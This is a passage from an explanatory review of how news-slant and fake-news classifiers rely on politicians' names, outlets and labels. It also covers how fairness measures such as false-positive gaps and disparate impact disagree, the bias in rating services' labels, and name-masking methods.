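The classifier used five-character sequences, so its strongest features include fragments of names. "Donal" and "onald" indicated left-wing sites, while "illar" and "llary" indicated right-wing ones. Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues report that each name was more frequent on one hyperpartisan side and that neither was frequent in the mainstream articles. Each side evidently wrote more about the candidate it opposed, so a program that treated frequent mentions as a sign of support would mistake each side for the other.

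The word "cnn" was also a strong feature for identifying mainstream news when the training data included CNN's articles. It was of little use on the test articles, which came from other publishers and rarely contained it. A candidate's name is more likely to help classify articles from a new outlet, because several outlets with the same politics may focus on the same opponent.

However, the advantage of content words may not come from names. Other strong features for left-wing sites were "racis" and "etty", the second probably from Getty Images credits. Nobody masked only the names in this experiment, so the share of the nine-point difference in macro-F1 due to names is unknown.

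The two studies' apparent disagreement about whether style or content is more useful comes mainly from their different tasks. Potthast and colleagues found style more useful with two labels, but with three they found content more useful, like the masking study. The masking study also measured style more narrowly, without readability scores, links or paragraph lengths, which may be why its gap between content and style was so wide. When Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues ran the earlier system on their cleaned articles, the gap was only two points, 0.63 against 0.61.

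In a follow-up, *Masking and Transformer-based Models for Hyperpartisanship Detection in News* (2021), Sánchez-Junquera, Rosso and colleagues raised macro-F1 to 0.86 by using BERT on only about the first 200 words or word pieces of each article. The text was unmasked, so the result doesn't show whether BERT used names, style or both. All the articles also came from the same few days of one election campaign. Potthast and colleagues consider topic words less practical because news topics change quickly.

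### A competition with two kinds of label

SemEval-2019 Task 4 was an international competition to detect hyperpartisan news, and 42 teams completed it. Kiesel and colleagues organised it and supplied two datasets. For the smaller one, three people rated each article from 1 (no hyperpartisan content) to 5 (extreme). The organisers removed articles on which the raters disagreed too much or were unsure, which left 1,273. They released 645 for training and kept 628 for testing, half of them hyperpartisan.

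The larger dataset had 754,000 articles from 383 publishers, with publisher-level labels based on lists from BuzzFeed and Media Bias/Fact Check. No publisher's articles were in both the training and test sets of either dataset. The teams competed under invented names, and four of them illustrate how differently the same system could perform on the two test sets:

| Team | Accuracy, article labels | Accuracy, publisher labels |
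|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | 82.2% (1st) | 64.3% (8th) |
| Dick Preston | 80.3% (5th) | 51.4% (27th) |
| Tintin | 65.6% (27th) | 70.6% (1st) |
| Brenda Starr | 57.5% (36th) | 66.4% (3rd) |

Tintin, which used only word sequences, ranked first at predicting publishers' labels but 27th at predicting people's judgements of articles. Brenda Starr's precision and recall on the article labels imply that it classified about 90 per cent of the test articles as hyperpartisan.

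Kiesel and colleagues suggest that the publisher-level labels are wrong for the most informative articles, which are neutral articles from hyperpartisan outlets and hyperpartisan articles from other outlets. For example, if the announcement of Clinton's speech were labeled correctly, a classifier would learn from it that her name can appear in neutral news. Because the announcement has its publisher's label, the classifier instead learns to associate her name more strongly with partisanship.

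Many teams therefore struggled to benefit from the larger dataset. The winner trained only on the 645 articles with individual labels. Some teams trained a model on those articles, then discarded every article in the larger dataset whose label the model contradicted. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) later used the same data but left out the publisher-labelled articles because of the errors in their labels.

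The article-level labels have limits too. Agreement between the raters was 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The organisers had also removed the most disputed articles, so the winner's 82 per cent applies to relatively clear cases.

One team looked at whether the types of named entities in an article, such as people or organisations, helped predict its label. In preliminary tests, the only useful type was nationalities and religious or political groups, which includes words such as "Republicans". This suggests that merely mentioning people or places is not a sign of hyperpartisanship. The result is weaker evidence about individual names, because the team counted Trump and a local mayor as the same type.

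### Balancing topics and hiding the outlet

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, tried to build a dataset in which neither the topic nor the outlet would reveal an article's politics. They collected 34,737 articles, covering 109 topics and 73 outlets, from AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage of the same story. Of these, 12,003 were labelled left, 9,743 centre and 12,991 right.

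Balancing the topics weakens many associations between names and labels. If left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets all cover an election, the candidates' names appear under all three labels. Outlets on one side can still mention a candidate more often than other outlets do, or quote different politicians, so some associations can remain. Baly and colleagues also deleted the names of authors and outlets from the texts.

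An article's label differed from its outlet's overall label in 1,080 cases, or 3 per cent. Such close agreement could mean that outlets are consistent, or that AllSides' ratings of outlets influenced the labels on their articles. Either way, a classifier that recognises the outlet can get nearly every label right.

To find out whether BERT did this, Baly and colleagues tested it twice on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. The training data included other articles from those outlets in the first test but none in the second, a kind of split that Zhou and colleagues later used for reliability labels. Accuracy fell from 79.8 to 36.8 per cent, below the 41.7 per cent that a program would get by always choosing the most common label. In a separate experiment, BERT picked the correct outlet from 73 for 80 per cent of articles, even though the names had been deleted.

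The researchers then tried two ways of discouraging BERT from recognising outlets. The first, adversarial training, adds a second classifier that tries to name the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article. The training procedure adjusts BERT to minimise

(error in predicting politics) − λ × (error in predicting the outlet)

A larger error in predicting the outlet lowers this total, so BERT improves by producing representations that reveal the politics but hide the outlet. The constant λ sets how much hiding the outlet counts, and 0.7 worked best. The two aims conflict because nearly all of an outlet's articles have the same political label, so any representation that reveals the politics also narrows down the outlet.

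The second method, triplet loss, uses three articles on the same topic. An example would be a right-leaning article from outlet A (the anchor), a right-leaning one from outlet B (the positive) and a left-leaning one from outlet A (the negative). BERT represents each article as a point, and *D* is the distance between two points. The loss is

max(*D*(anchor, positive) − *D*(anchor, negative) + margin, 0)

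With a margin of 1, a distance of 2.0 to the positive and 2.5 to the negative gives a loss of 0.5. Training reduces the loss by moving the two right-leaning articles closer together and the two from outlet A further apart. A name that all three articles mention equally often doesn't help with this.

| BERT's training and information | Accuracy on new outlets |
|---|---|
| Article text | 36.8% |
| Article text, adversarial training | 46.2% |
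| Article text, triplet loss | 51.4% |
| Article text, triplet loss, Twitter followers' profiles | 72.0% |

Triplet loss added almost 15 points, but almost half of the articles were still misclassified. The method also depends on the few articles whose labels differ from their outlet's overall label. The anchor and the negative share an outlet but have different labels, so at least one of them must be such an article. The dataset has only 1,080 of these articles, and Baly and colleagues used 35,017 triplets. If all the triplets followed the design, each of these articles appeared in more than 30 triplets on average.

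The last row adds information about the outlet, taken from how its Twitter followers describe themselves. These profiles alone gave 62.7 per cent accuracy. Most of the rise to 72 per cent therefore comes from knowing the outlet, much as a language model's classification may change when the outlet's name is included. The added information is useful for labelling articles, but the higher accuracy isn't evidence that BERT had become better at recognising slant in the text.

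### Phrases from politicians' speech

Instead of learning from labelled articles, some researchers start with phrases that politicians of one party use more than their opponents do, and count them in the news. Wihbey, Dias Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Ideological Nature of Journalists' Social Networks on Twitter*, collected 150,000 public statements by members of Congress. They scored each phrase by how many Republicans (*R*) and Democrats (*D*) had used it at least once. Their formula also adjusts for the sizes of the parties and the number of phrases, but with 642,990 phrases it reduces almost exactly to

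ln[(*R* + 1) / (*D* + 1)]

A phrase that 60 Republicans and 9 Democrats used would score ln(61/10), or 1.8. Positive scores lean right and negative ones lean left. The adjustment for party size has almost no effect, so a phrase that all 276 Republicans and all 229 Democrats used would still score 0.19, an offset too small to matter for strongly partisan phrases.

The top left-leaning phrases included "voting rights", "minimum wage" and "gun violence". The top right-leaning phrases included "illegal immigrants", "obamacare" and "nuclear deal with iran". "Obamacare" contains a politician's name, and "nuclear deal with iran" contains a country's. Wihbey and colleagues hand-picked 57 of the highest-scoring phrases for each side. They then used a similar formula to score each journalist by the number of right-leaning and left-leaning phrases in the journalist's articles.

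The scores sensibly placed HuffPost and Vox at the left extreme and Breitbart and *National Review* at the right. But they also placed David Sanger, who covers national security for the *New York Times*, among the most right-leaning writers, though Wihbey and colleagues note that most observers would not consider him particularly partisan. His subject probably explains the score, because a reporter covering Iran or terrorism can hardly avoid phrases that Republicans also use often.

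Members of Congress can avoid subjects that don't suit their party, but news reporters often can't. Democrats in the data were much more likely than Republicans to discuss mass shootings, whereas news outlets of all kinds report them. The researchers chose phrases by hand to reduce this problem, but that makes the result depend on their judgement. Counting phrases also ignores framing, so an article that argues against a higher minimum wage shifts its author's estimated position to the left each time it mentions the phrase.

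In *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Saleh, Baly and colleagues (2019) built lists of left-leaning and right-leaning words and scored each article on both. Their full system, which also measured style and vocabulary, reached 72.9 per cent on the competition's article-level labels and came 20th.

Quotation is another weakness, because a left-wing newspaper may repeat a right-wing slogan in order to criticise it. Sobhy (2026), in *FrIdéo*, deals with this in a study of 30 French news outlets. One part of the study searches articles for 35 politically loaded expressions, such as "grand remplacement" (great replacement) on the right and "violences policières" (police violence) on the left. It separates plain uses from those in quotation marks or with distancing words such as "so-called". An article counts for a side only if plain uses of that side's expressions outnumber the distanced ones.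 The outlet's score is

(right articles − left articles) / (right articles + left articles)

which runs from −1 to +1. Excluding quoted uses moved the communist newspaper *L'Humanité* from −0.68 to −0.82 and the left-wing *Libération* from −0.39 to −0.55. Simple counting had placed both too far to the right because they often quoted right-wing terms critically. The same problem affects names. "Hillary" appears in attacks on Clinton, in praise of her and in neutral reports, and a simple count can't distinguish them.

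The method also detected a change of editorial line. The *Journal du Dimanche* scored −0.16 before new management installed a far-right editor in June 2023, +0.30 in the following six months and +0.57 in the first half of 2024. Sobhy calculates these scores from many articles, so they describe outlets rather than single articles. Factual reporting can still distort them. Sobhy rejected "émeutiers" (rioters) as a right-wing expression because it matched ordinary reports of events such as the unrest in New Caledonia in 2024.

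### New outlets, later years and unfamiliar politicians

A name that is good evidence of slant in one year may not be in another. Lyu and colleagues trained BERT on headlines from the SemEval competition and tested it on headlines from a year left out of training. Accuracy was 47 per cent for 2016, 48 per cent for 2017 and 66 per cent for 2018. Changes in the news only partly explain these results, because the labels described whole articles and some headlines do not indicate the article's slant.

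They then labelled 2,200 headlines from 2014 to 2022 themselves and trained BERT on those. When they left one of the nine outlets out of the training data and tested on its headlines, accuracy was between 83 and 85 per cent, so BERT evidently didn't rely on recognising the outlet. However, the training data covered every year, so this test doesn't show how accurate the model would be on headlines with new names.

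Lyu and colleagues had BERT label 1.8 million headlines, then trained simpler models to reproduce its labels so they could see which words mattered. In right-leaning outlets, "Biden" was an influential sign of a hyperpartisan headline in 2014–2016 but of an ordinary one in 2021–2022. In centrist outlets, "Trump" in 2017–2020 and "Biden" in 2021–2022 were signs of hyperpartisan headlines, though each man was president at the time. The change in right-leaning outlets is therefore hard to explain by the many routine reports that name a sitting president. These results show which words predict BERT's labels, which contain errors, so they are weaker evidence about what human readers would consider partisan.

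More recent models still have difficulty with new outlets. In *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, Chatterjee and Bauer (2026) selected articles from Baly and colleagues' dataset to balance the three political labels and the topics. They excluded the test outlets from every stage of their own training. Their RoBERTa models had macro-F1 scores of 31 to 37 per cent, while random guessing would score about 33. They call these results exploratory because they used the test labels to choose the models' settings.

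Chatterjee and Bauer also used triplet loss, but they chose the articles in each triplet only by political label. Baly and colleagues also matched topics and contrasted outlets. Their macro-F1 on new outlets was higher, at 48 per cent. Their choice of triplets may partly explain the higher score, although the two studies also used different test articles.

Additional training can make a model's error rates differ between outlets even if they were similar before. In another experiment, Chatterjee and Bauer tested models on finding sentences that annotators had marked as biased in wording. One model missed 52 per cent of these sentences at Fox News and 53 per cent at the *New York Times*. After additional training on the themes and tone of news articles, it missed 45 and 37 per cent. Someone who used the retrained model to compare the outlets would overlook a larger share of the biased sentences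 at Fox, and might wrongly conclude that the *Times* used more biased language.

Their experiment on stance, meaning whether a tweet is for or against a given person or idea, comes closest to testing the effect of names. Models trained on tweets about Hillary Clinton, abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism were also tested on tweets about Donald Trump, who was not a target in training. An ordinary RoBERTa model scored 71 per cent on new tweets about the training targets but only 20 per cent on those about Trump. Further training on political news raised the Trump score to 35 per cent at best. Learning to recognise attitudes towards one set of targets evidently didn't transfer well to another politician. But tweets about Trump also differ in their issues, slogans and hashtags, so the drop can't be attributed to his name alone.

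## Whether the classifiers are politically biased

A classifier that treats certain politicians' names as signs of fake news may wrongly flag reliable outlets that often write about those politicians. Critics would call this political bias, but the phrase has at least three meanings, and researchers measure each differently.

One form of political bias is a difference in error rates between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. To measure it, researchers divide the outlets that a rater considers reliable into these two groups and compare the false-positive rates. They can compare false-negative rates among unreliable outlets in the same way.

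A classifier can also be called biased if it labels a smaller share of one side's articles real, whether or not those labels are correct. Disparate impact is the share for right-leaning outlets divided by the share for left-leaning ones, so a value of 1 means the shares are equal. The parity gap is the difference between the two shares in percentage points.

Bias can also mean that the verdict changes when only the politician's name changes, which a name-swap test detects.

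### How the measures can disagree

Imagine 100 articles from left-leaning outlets, 20 of them unreliable, and 100 from right-leaning outlets, 50 of them unreliable. Two invented classifiers sort them:

| Classifier | Reliable articles flagged, left | Reliable articles flagged, right | Called real, left | Called real, right | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 | 80 | 50 | 0.625 |
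| B | 15 of 80 | 0 of 50 | 65 | 65 | 1 |

Classifier A makes no mistakes, but its disparate impact is 50/80, or 0.625, which looks like strong bias against the right. Classifier B labels 65 articles on each side as real, so its disparate impact is perfect. Its accuracy is also the same for both sides, at 85 per cent, with 15 mistakes on each. But all its mistakes on the left are reliable articles that it flags, and all its mistakes on the right are unreliable articles that it labels as real, so its false-positive rate is 19 per cent for the left and zero for the right.

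If a larger share of one side's news is unreliable, an error-free classifier will call a smaller share of that side's articles real. Requiring equal shares for both sides therefore forces the classifier to make errors, unless the dataset's labels are wrong.

Error rates and shares compare outlets, while a name-swap test compares politicians, so they can give different results. A classifier that only counts exclamation marks will pass every name-swap test, but it will wrongly flag more articles from credible right-leaning outlets if they use more exclamation marks than credible left-leaning ones. A classifier that flags every article containing "Trump" will fail the name-swap test badly, but its false-positive rates will be equal if reliable outlets on both sides mention him equally often.

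### False alarms about credible conservative outlets

Bozarth and Budak tested five published classifiers on their collection of 2016 election articles from 1,390 outlets. They trained each classifier on articles from a random 90 per cent of the outlets, tested it on articles from the rest, and repeated this ten times. All five wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative outlets more often than those from credible liberal ones.

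The paper gives exact figures for two of them. The NELA classifier in this table is a program, not the news collection of the same name.

| Classifier | What it uses | F1 | Gap in false-positive rates | Gap in false-negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOAX | Which users shared which articles | 0.42 | 40 points | 57 points |
| NELA | Style, tone and complexity of the text | 0.39 | 10 points | 0 |

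HOAX wrongly flagged credible conservative outlets far more often than credible liberal ones and missed liberal fake-news sites far more often than conservative ones, so both errors favour the left. NELA's gap was much smaller, and it was the only one of the five that was no longer statistically significant after Bozarth and Budak corrected for the number of comparisons. The significance of the other gaps is probably somewhat overstated, because the ten test sets came from the same pool of outlets and are not fully independent.

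HOAX classifies articles by who shared them, not by their text. It starts with articles already labelled real or fake and passes the labels along a network of users and the articles they shared. If a user has shared five articles labelled fake and one labelled real, HOAX will treat anything else that user shares as probably fake, even a careful report from a credible conservative newspaper. Its error rates can therefore differ by political leaning even though it uses no names or other words from the articles.

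Bozarth and Budak suggest two explanations. The first is that the training data contained far fewer liberal fake-news sites than conservative ones. For example, if a training set has 100 reliable articles from each side, plus 100 fake articles from the right and 20 from the left, half of the right-leaning articles are fake but only a sixth of the left-leaning ones. Anything that distinguishes the two sides, such as a slogan, a punctuation habit or a group of readers, then helps predict the label. A classifier that uses it will be more likely to label any right-leaning outlet as fake, including a credible one.

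Their second explanation is that some established conservative outlets repeated false claims from fake-news sites. If so, some of the "false" positives were classified correctly but had the wrong label, because each article was labeled only according to its outlet.

Four of the five classifiers also wrongly flagged small credible sites more often than large ones, and two wrongly flagged recently founded credible sites more often than older ones. Bozarth and Budak examined politics, size and age separately, so if credible conservative sites tend to be smaller or newer, that could explain some of the political gap. When they repeated the analysis on the NELA news collection, most differences were not significant, but that collection had only 130 labeled outlets.

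A larger test allows for some of these differences. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a transformer on the 4.2 million articles of *misinfo-general*, then used a regression to estimate its accuracy for each kind of outlet. The regression took account of how many training articles each outlet had. Ten times as many articles nearly doubled the odds of a correct classification. Media Bias/Fact Check uses "questionable source" for outlets it considers unreliable because of propaganda, false stories or similar faults.

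| Outlet's rating | Correct verdicts, left | Correct verdicts, centre | Correct verdicts, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Questionable source | 46% | 46% | 31% |

Verhoeven and colleagues' model wrongly flagged about 21 per cent of articles from a typical reliable outlet on the right, compared with 14 per cent on the left and 7 per cent in the centre. They conclude that models like theirs "discriminate against publishers of a particular political group".

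As the second row shows, the model also missed more articles from questionable outlets on the right (69 per cent) than on the left (54 per cent). It was therefore worse at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones on the right, whereas HOAX erred against right-leaning outlets and in favour of left-leaning ones. Both models disadvantage reliable conservative newspapers, but only HOAX also gives left-leaning fake-news sites an advantage.

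The model performed especially poorly on right-leaning outlets when its training data included none. Verhoeven and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. It fell from 0.56 on the kinds of outlets included in training to 0.19 on right-leaning ones. When they excluded left-leaning outlets instead, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30.

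### Similar accuracy, unequal shares

The same kind of system can look fair or unfair depending on the measure. Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms*, used about 102,000 articles from 24 outlets in the 2018 edition of NELA. They took the reliability labels from NewsGuard and the outlets' political leanings from BuzzFeed. Their five classifiers measured features such as length, readability, emotional tone and pronouns, along with words for political identity such as "democrat" and "republican". These are the averages over 100 random splits, with a last row calculated from the paper's list of outlets:

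| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy gap, left and right | Disparate impact | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 64.0% | 3.1 points | 0.74 | 15.6 points |
| Logistic regression | 63.9% | 3.8 points | 0.73 | 16.1 points |
| Neural network | 78.3% | 1.9 points | 0.67 | 20.9 points |
| Decision tree | 81.1% | 1.8 points | 0.65 | 22.9 points |
| Random forest | 87.9% | 1.4 points | 0.60 | 25.3 points |
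| The labels themselves | 100% | 0 | 0.55 | 32.3 points |

The accuracy gaps are all below 4 points and don't consistently favour either side. But all five classifiers called a much smaller share of right-leaning articles real. Park and colleagues compare the results with a threshold of 0.8 from US discrimination law, and all five fall below it. The comparison is only an analogy, because that law protects people, not publishers' political leanings.

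Most of the inequality comes from the labels, shown in the last row. The 12 left-leaning outlets supplied 37,495 articles, of which 26,768 (71 per cent) are labelled "real". The 12 right-leaning outlets supplied 65,095, of which 25,445 (39 per cent) are labelled "real". The ratio of these percentages is 0.55, so even the random forest was slightly less unequal than its labels. The more accurate classifiers tended to have a lower disparate impact because they reproduced the labels more closely, so a classifier could look fairer on this measure by making more mistakes.

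The random forest's error rates can also be estimated from the published figures. A disparate impact of 0.60 and a parity gap of 25.3 points mean that it classified about 64 per cent of left-leaning articles and 39 per cent of right-leaning ones as real. For every 100 left-leaning articles, it made 13 errors and classified about 7.6 fewer as real than were labelled real, so it must have flagged about 10.3 reliable articles and missed about 2.7 unreliable ones. Since 71 of every 100 left-leaning articles were reliable, the false-positive rate was about 14 per cent. The same calculation for the right gives 16 per cent. The false-negative rates were about 10 per cent on the left and 9 per cent on the right.

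This classifier was close to fair by the standard of equal error rates. However, its random splits put articles from the same 24 outlets in both the training and test data, so it could learn to recognise each credible conservative outlet. Bozarth and Budak's earlier study tested its five classifiers on new outlets. This classifier's error rates may not be equal on outlets missing from its training data.

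The imbalance in the labels between left-leaning and right-leaning articles depends heavily on two outlets. The Drudge Report, which mostly links to other sites' stories, and the blog Instapundit supplied 34,363 of the 39,650 right-leaning articles labelled fake. Without them, 83 per cent of the right-leaning articles would be labelled real, compared with 71 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and the disparate impact of the labels would be 1.16 in the right's favour. Verhoeven and colleagues removed the Drudge Report from their own dataset because sites like it include articles from other publishers, which are usually more reputable.

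### Forcing the shares together

Park and colleagues then tried to reduce the disparity with reject option classification, which changes a trained classifier's verdicts only when they are near the cut-off. If the range for changes is 0.4 to 0.6, the method labels a right-leaning article with a 0.45 probability of being real as "real", and a left-leaning one with a 0.55 probability as "fake". It therefore needs each publisher's political leaning as an input, and it can give identical articles different labels if their publishers' leanings differ.

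| Measure for the random forest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Parity gap | 25.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Accuracy | 87.85% | 82.67% |

Park and colleagues consider the loss of about 5 points of accuracy reasonable for such an improvement. But the correction also shifted errors from one side to the other. After it, the system called roughly 58 per cent of left-leaning articles and 55 per cent of right-leaning ones real. Only 39 per cent of the right-leaning articles were labelled real in the data, so the system must have called at least a quarter of the unreliable ones real. On the left, it must have flagged at least 18 per cent of the reliable articles as fake, while the overall accuracy implies a false-positive rate of at most about 6 per cent on the right. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that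 the correction made nearly equal false-positive rates clearly unequal.

Park and colleagues defend equal shares by comparing reliability labels with scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. SAT scores may partly reflect past injustice even though they seem objective, so a system that reproduces them accurately can still be unfair. Park and colleagues also expect conservatives to reject a detector that favours left-leaning articles so visibly. Both arguments are stronger if the labels are unfair to the right. If the labels are accurate, the correction hides a real difference by letting through more unreliable news from one side.

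### Whether the labels are biased

Several studies find that unreliable news is more common on the American right. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, a study of how well people on each side recognise false news, cites earlier research finding that over 90 per cent of articles from fake-news sites before the 2016 election favoured Trump. In a random sample of tweets in *Friends as Sensors* (2026), the middle half of those linking to left-leaning outlets had NewsGuard scores between 80 and 100, compared with 30 to 69.5 for those linking to right-leaning outlets. The paper attributes this difference to the supply of news, since low-scoring outlets are concentrated on the right.

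Someone who distrusts NewsGuard won't find those scores persuasive, so evidence from other judges is more useful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. A post counted as misleading only if a diverse group of users agreed, and no professional fact-checker was involved. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X. This evidence concerns people's posts, not outlets' articles, so it supports the claim about outlets only indirectly.

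*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, a study of seven social media platforms, cites earlier work in which groups of laypeople, with equal numbers from each political side, rated news sites. Their ratings correlated very highly with those of fact-checkers and NewsGuard. This agreement is hard to attribute to left-wing raters, although laypeople may rate outlets higher partly because they have heard of them.

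*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. One rater's opinions are therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern, but raters could also agree because they share the same assumptions.

Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, audited the NewsGuard database itself. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute where several of them work, reported their main political finding in a statement titled *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. Right-leaning American outlets did receive lower scores. Lühring told ScienceBlog that small, highly partisan sites tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency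 that NewsGuard looks for.

This explanation answers the charge that NewsGuard marks outlets down for their opinions, but an accurate site can still score badly for its practices alone. If such sites are more common on the right, right-leaning sites will score lower on average even when raters apply the criteria fairly. A classifier trained on these labels then learns to classify accurate articles as unreliable.

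Turning the scores into two labels makes this worse. Jana Lasser, one of the auditors, warns in the Complexity Science Hub's press release that a simple division into trustworthy and untrustworthy can give very different results as the database changes. In *Friends as Sensors*, the upper end of the range for right-leaning links was 69.5 in both samples, which suggests that one widely shared outlet has exactly that score. NewsGuard's cut-off is 60, so if such an outlet lost ten points, all its articles in the training data would change from reliable to unreliable.

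The case against Media Bias/Fact Check is stronger. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) criticises the site's published method, which had little detail until 2025. In the 2024 version, the main explanation of how the site rated political bias was about 800 words long. Its worked example gave CNN an average of 5.5 for left-wing bias. One of the four scores in that average was for factual reporting and sourcing, and was based on CNN's failed fact checks. Another was for political affiliation, and was based partly on the other outlets that CNN's owner held.

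Media Bias/Fact Check's factual score includes a penalty for one-sidedness, so its ratings of reliability and political bias are not independent. This affects the findings about error rates in Bozarth and Budak and in Verhoeven and colleagues, because both studies took outlets' reliability and politics from the site. Verhoeven and colleagues say its labels correlate well with professional ratings, but acknowledge that the site has a narrow, US-centred view and that relying on one rater is a limitation.

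The asymmetry in unreliable news is probably real, because professional raters, partisan-balanced crowds and X users all find it. Its size is much less certain, because removing two outlets from Park and colleagues' data would reverse it. A low disparate impact is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is biased. A higher false-positive rate for reliable right-leaning outlets is better evidence, because it includes only outlets that the rater has already judged reliable.

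### The political dispute over NewsGuard

US regulators have also scrutinized outlet ratings. In November 2024, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The same month, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media, and he later said that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". This account and most of the dates that follow come from the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

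In May 2025, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records of its ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, then asked the agency in January 2026 to withdraw the order, and sued in February. Its complaint also challenged a condition the FTC had attached to the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. The condition in effect stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. In March, the FTC refused to withdraw the order and denied that its investigation was retaliation for protected speech.

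The FTC dropped its demand for records in April 2026, after settling with three other advertising companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the three companies had agreed not to collude in using NewsGuard or similar firms to control where they bought advertising. NewsGuard replied that the settlement extended the campaign against it. A judge refused to temporarily block the FTC's measures because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. By early October, an appeals panel had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

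The case is about free speech, competition and the powers of a regulator, so a ruling for either side would not establish whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate. It could still affect research, because Park and colleagues and many others use the ratings as labels, and advertising agencies help pay for them.

### Who pays for a false positive

A wrong verdict can do the most direct damage through advertising. Bozarth and Budak note that Google and Facebook had barred hundreds of fake-news sites from their advertising services, and that a credible site mistaken for one would lose considerable income. Small sites have the least money to absorb such a loss, and most of the classifiers in the study wrongly flagged them more often than larger ones. A local conservative newspaper could be at risk on both counts.

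Readers lose access to accurate reporting as well. Four of the five classifiers, including all those that rely only on the article's text, wrongly flagged credible stories about scandals more often than credible stories about policy or the election. Scandal stories may change votes. Verhoeven and colleagues object more broadly that a platform restrains speech in advance if it automatically blocks articles before anyone reads them. Greater accuracy reduces the harm but does not remove this problem.

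A platform concerned mainly about these costs should prefer a classifier with high precision, even if more fake news gets through. It can also choose a slightly weaker classifier whose errors are fairer. In Bozarth and Budak's test, choosing NELA over HOAX would have lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the gap in false-positive rates from 40 points to 10.

### How much of the gap comes from names

It is well established that some politicians' names occur mostly under one label in the training data, and that several classifiers wrongly flag credible right-leaning outlets more often than credible left-leaning ones. The claim that the names cause the unequal errors is an inference.

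A bias against conservative outlets is plausible. Right-wing sites in 2016 wrote about Hillary Clinton more than other outlets did, and most fake-news sites were on the right. A classifier could therefore learn to treat "Hillary" as a sign of fake news and wrongly flag credible conservative outlets, which probably also named her often.

But HOAX has the largest published gap, and its input doesn't include names in the text. NELA relies on style, and the three most useful features in Park and colleagues' random forest were neutral tone, headline length and article length. Names can't explain those results directly. They might explain more of the gap for the other classifiers in Bozarth and Budak's study that use an article's words, but the paper doesn't separate names from other words.

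A politician's name can also bias a classifier against that politician's opponents. Left-wing sites in 2016 wrote more about Trump, the candidate they opposed. A classifier that treats "Trump" as a sign of fake news could therefore flag more left-leaning articles, even though Republicans would see it as biased against their candidate. On ISOT, "Trump" and "Hillary" were both signs of fake news, so their effects on the two sides might partly cancel.

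A single name would also need an implausibly strong effect to produce a large gap. Suppose credible right-leaning outlets name Clinton in 30 per cent of their articles and credible left-leaning ones in 15 per cent. Her name would have to change the verdict from real to fake in two thirds of the articles that contain it to create a 10-point gap. When Flores and Hao swapped politicians' names, only 4 per cent of verdicts changed in their accurate classifier and 20 per cent in their inaccurate one. At those rates, her name would add between 0.6 and 3 points to the gap. Dozens of names could add more if they all affected verdicts in the same direction.

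A direct test would be to run one classifier on the same reliable articles with and without the politicians' names, then compare how much the false-positive rate changed for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Neither Bozarth and Budak nor Verhoeven and colleagues made this comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from names.

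## Removing or neutralising names

If names mislead a classifier, a developer can remove or mask them in the articles before training. Researchers have done this mainly to make classifiers more accurate on later or unfamiliar news, and rarely to equalise errors between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Because it changes only the text, it doesn't require knowing a publisher's politics, whereas correcting directly for unequal errors does.

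### Deletion, tags and offices

Murayama and colleagues compared five kinds of masking. Recognition software first finds the names in a text and classifies each as a person, a place or another type of entity. A second step deletes or replaces them. If the software makes no mistakes, the invented sentence about Trump and the governors comes out like this:

| Treatment | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Trump met governors in Washington on Tuesday |
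| Deletion | met governors in on Tuesday |
| Generic tags | PER met governors in LOC on Tuesday |
| Office | President of the United States met governors in Washington on Tuesday |
| Office, other names deleted | President of the United States met governors in on Tuesday |
| Office, other names tagged | President of the United States met governors in LOC on Tuesday |

Deletion removes the most information and leaves broken sentences. Generic tags keep the grammar and show that a person met the governors somewhere. But they also preserve the number of people in the text, which a classifier can use as a cue if false stories name more people than true ones do.

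Using the same tag for every person also hides who is who. "Trump accused Biden of lying, and Biden denied it" becomes "PER accused PER of lying, and PER denied it", which no longer shows who denied lying. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, avoided this by numbering the tags, so that Trump would be person 1 and Biden person 2 throughout.

The office comes from Wikidata, a free database that lists the positions a person has held. If Wikidata lists none, the method uses the person's occupation. Obama in a claim from 2013 and Trump in a post from 2020 both become "President of the United States", so what a classifier learned about one president also applies to the next. The replacement hides the president's identity and party from the reader.

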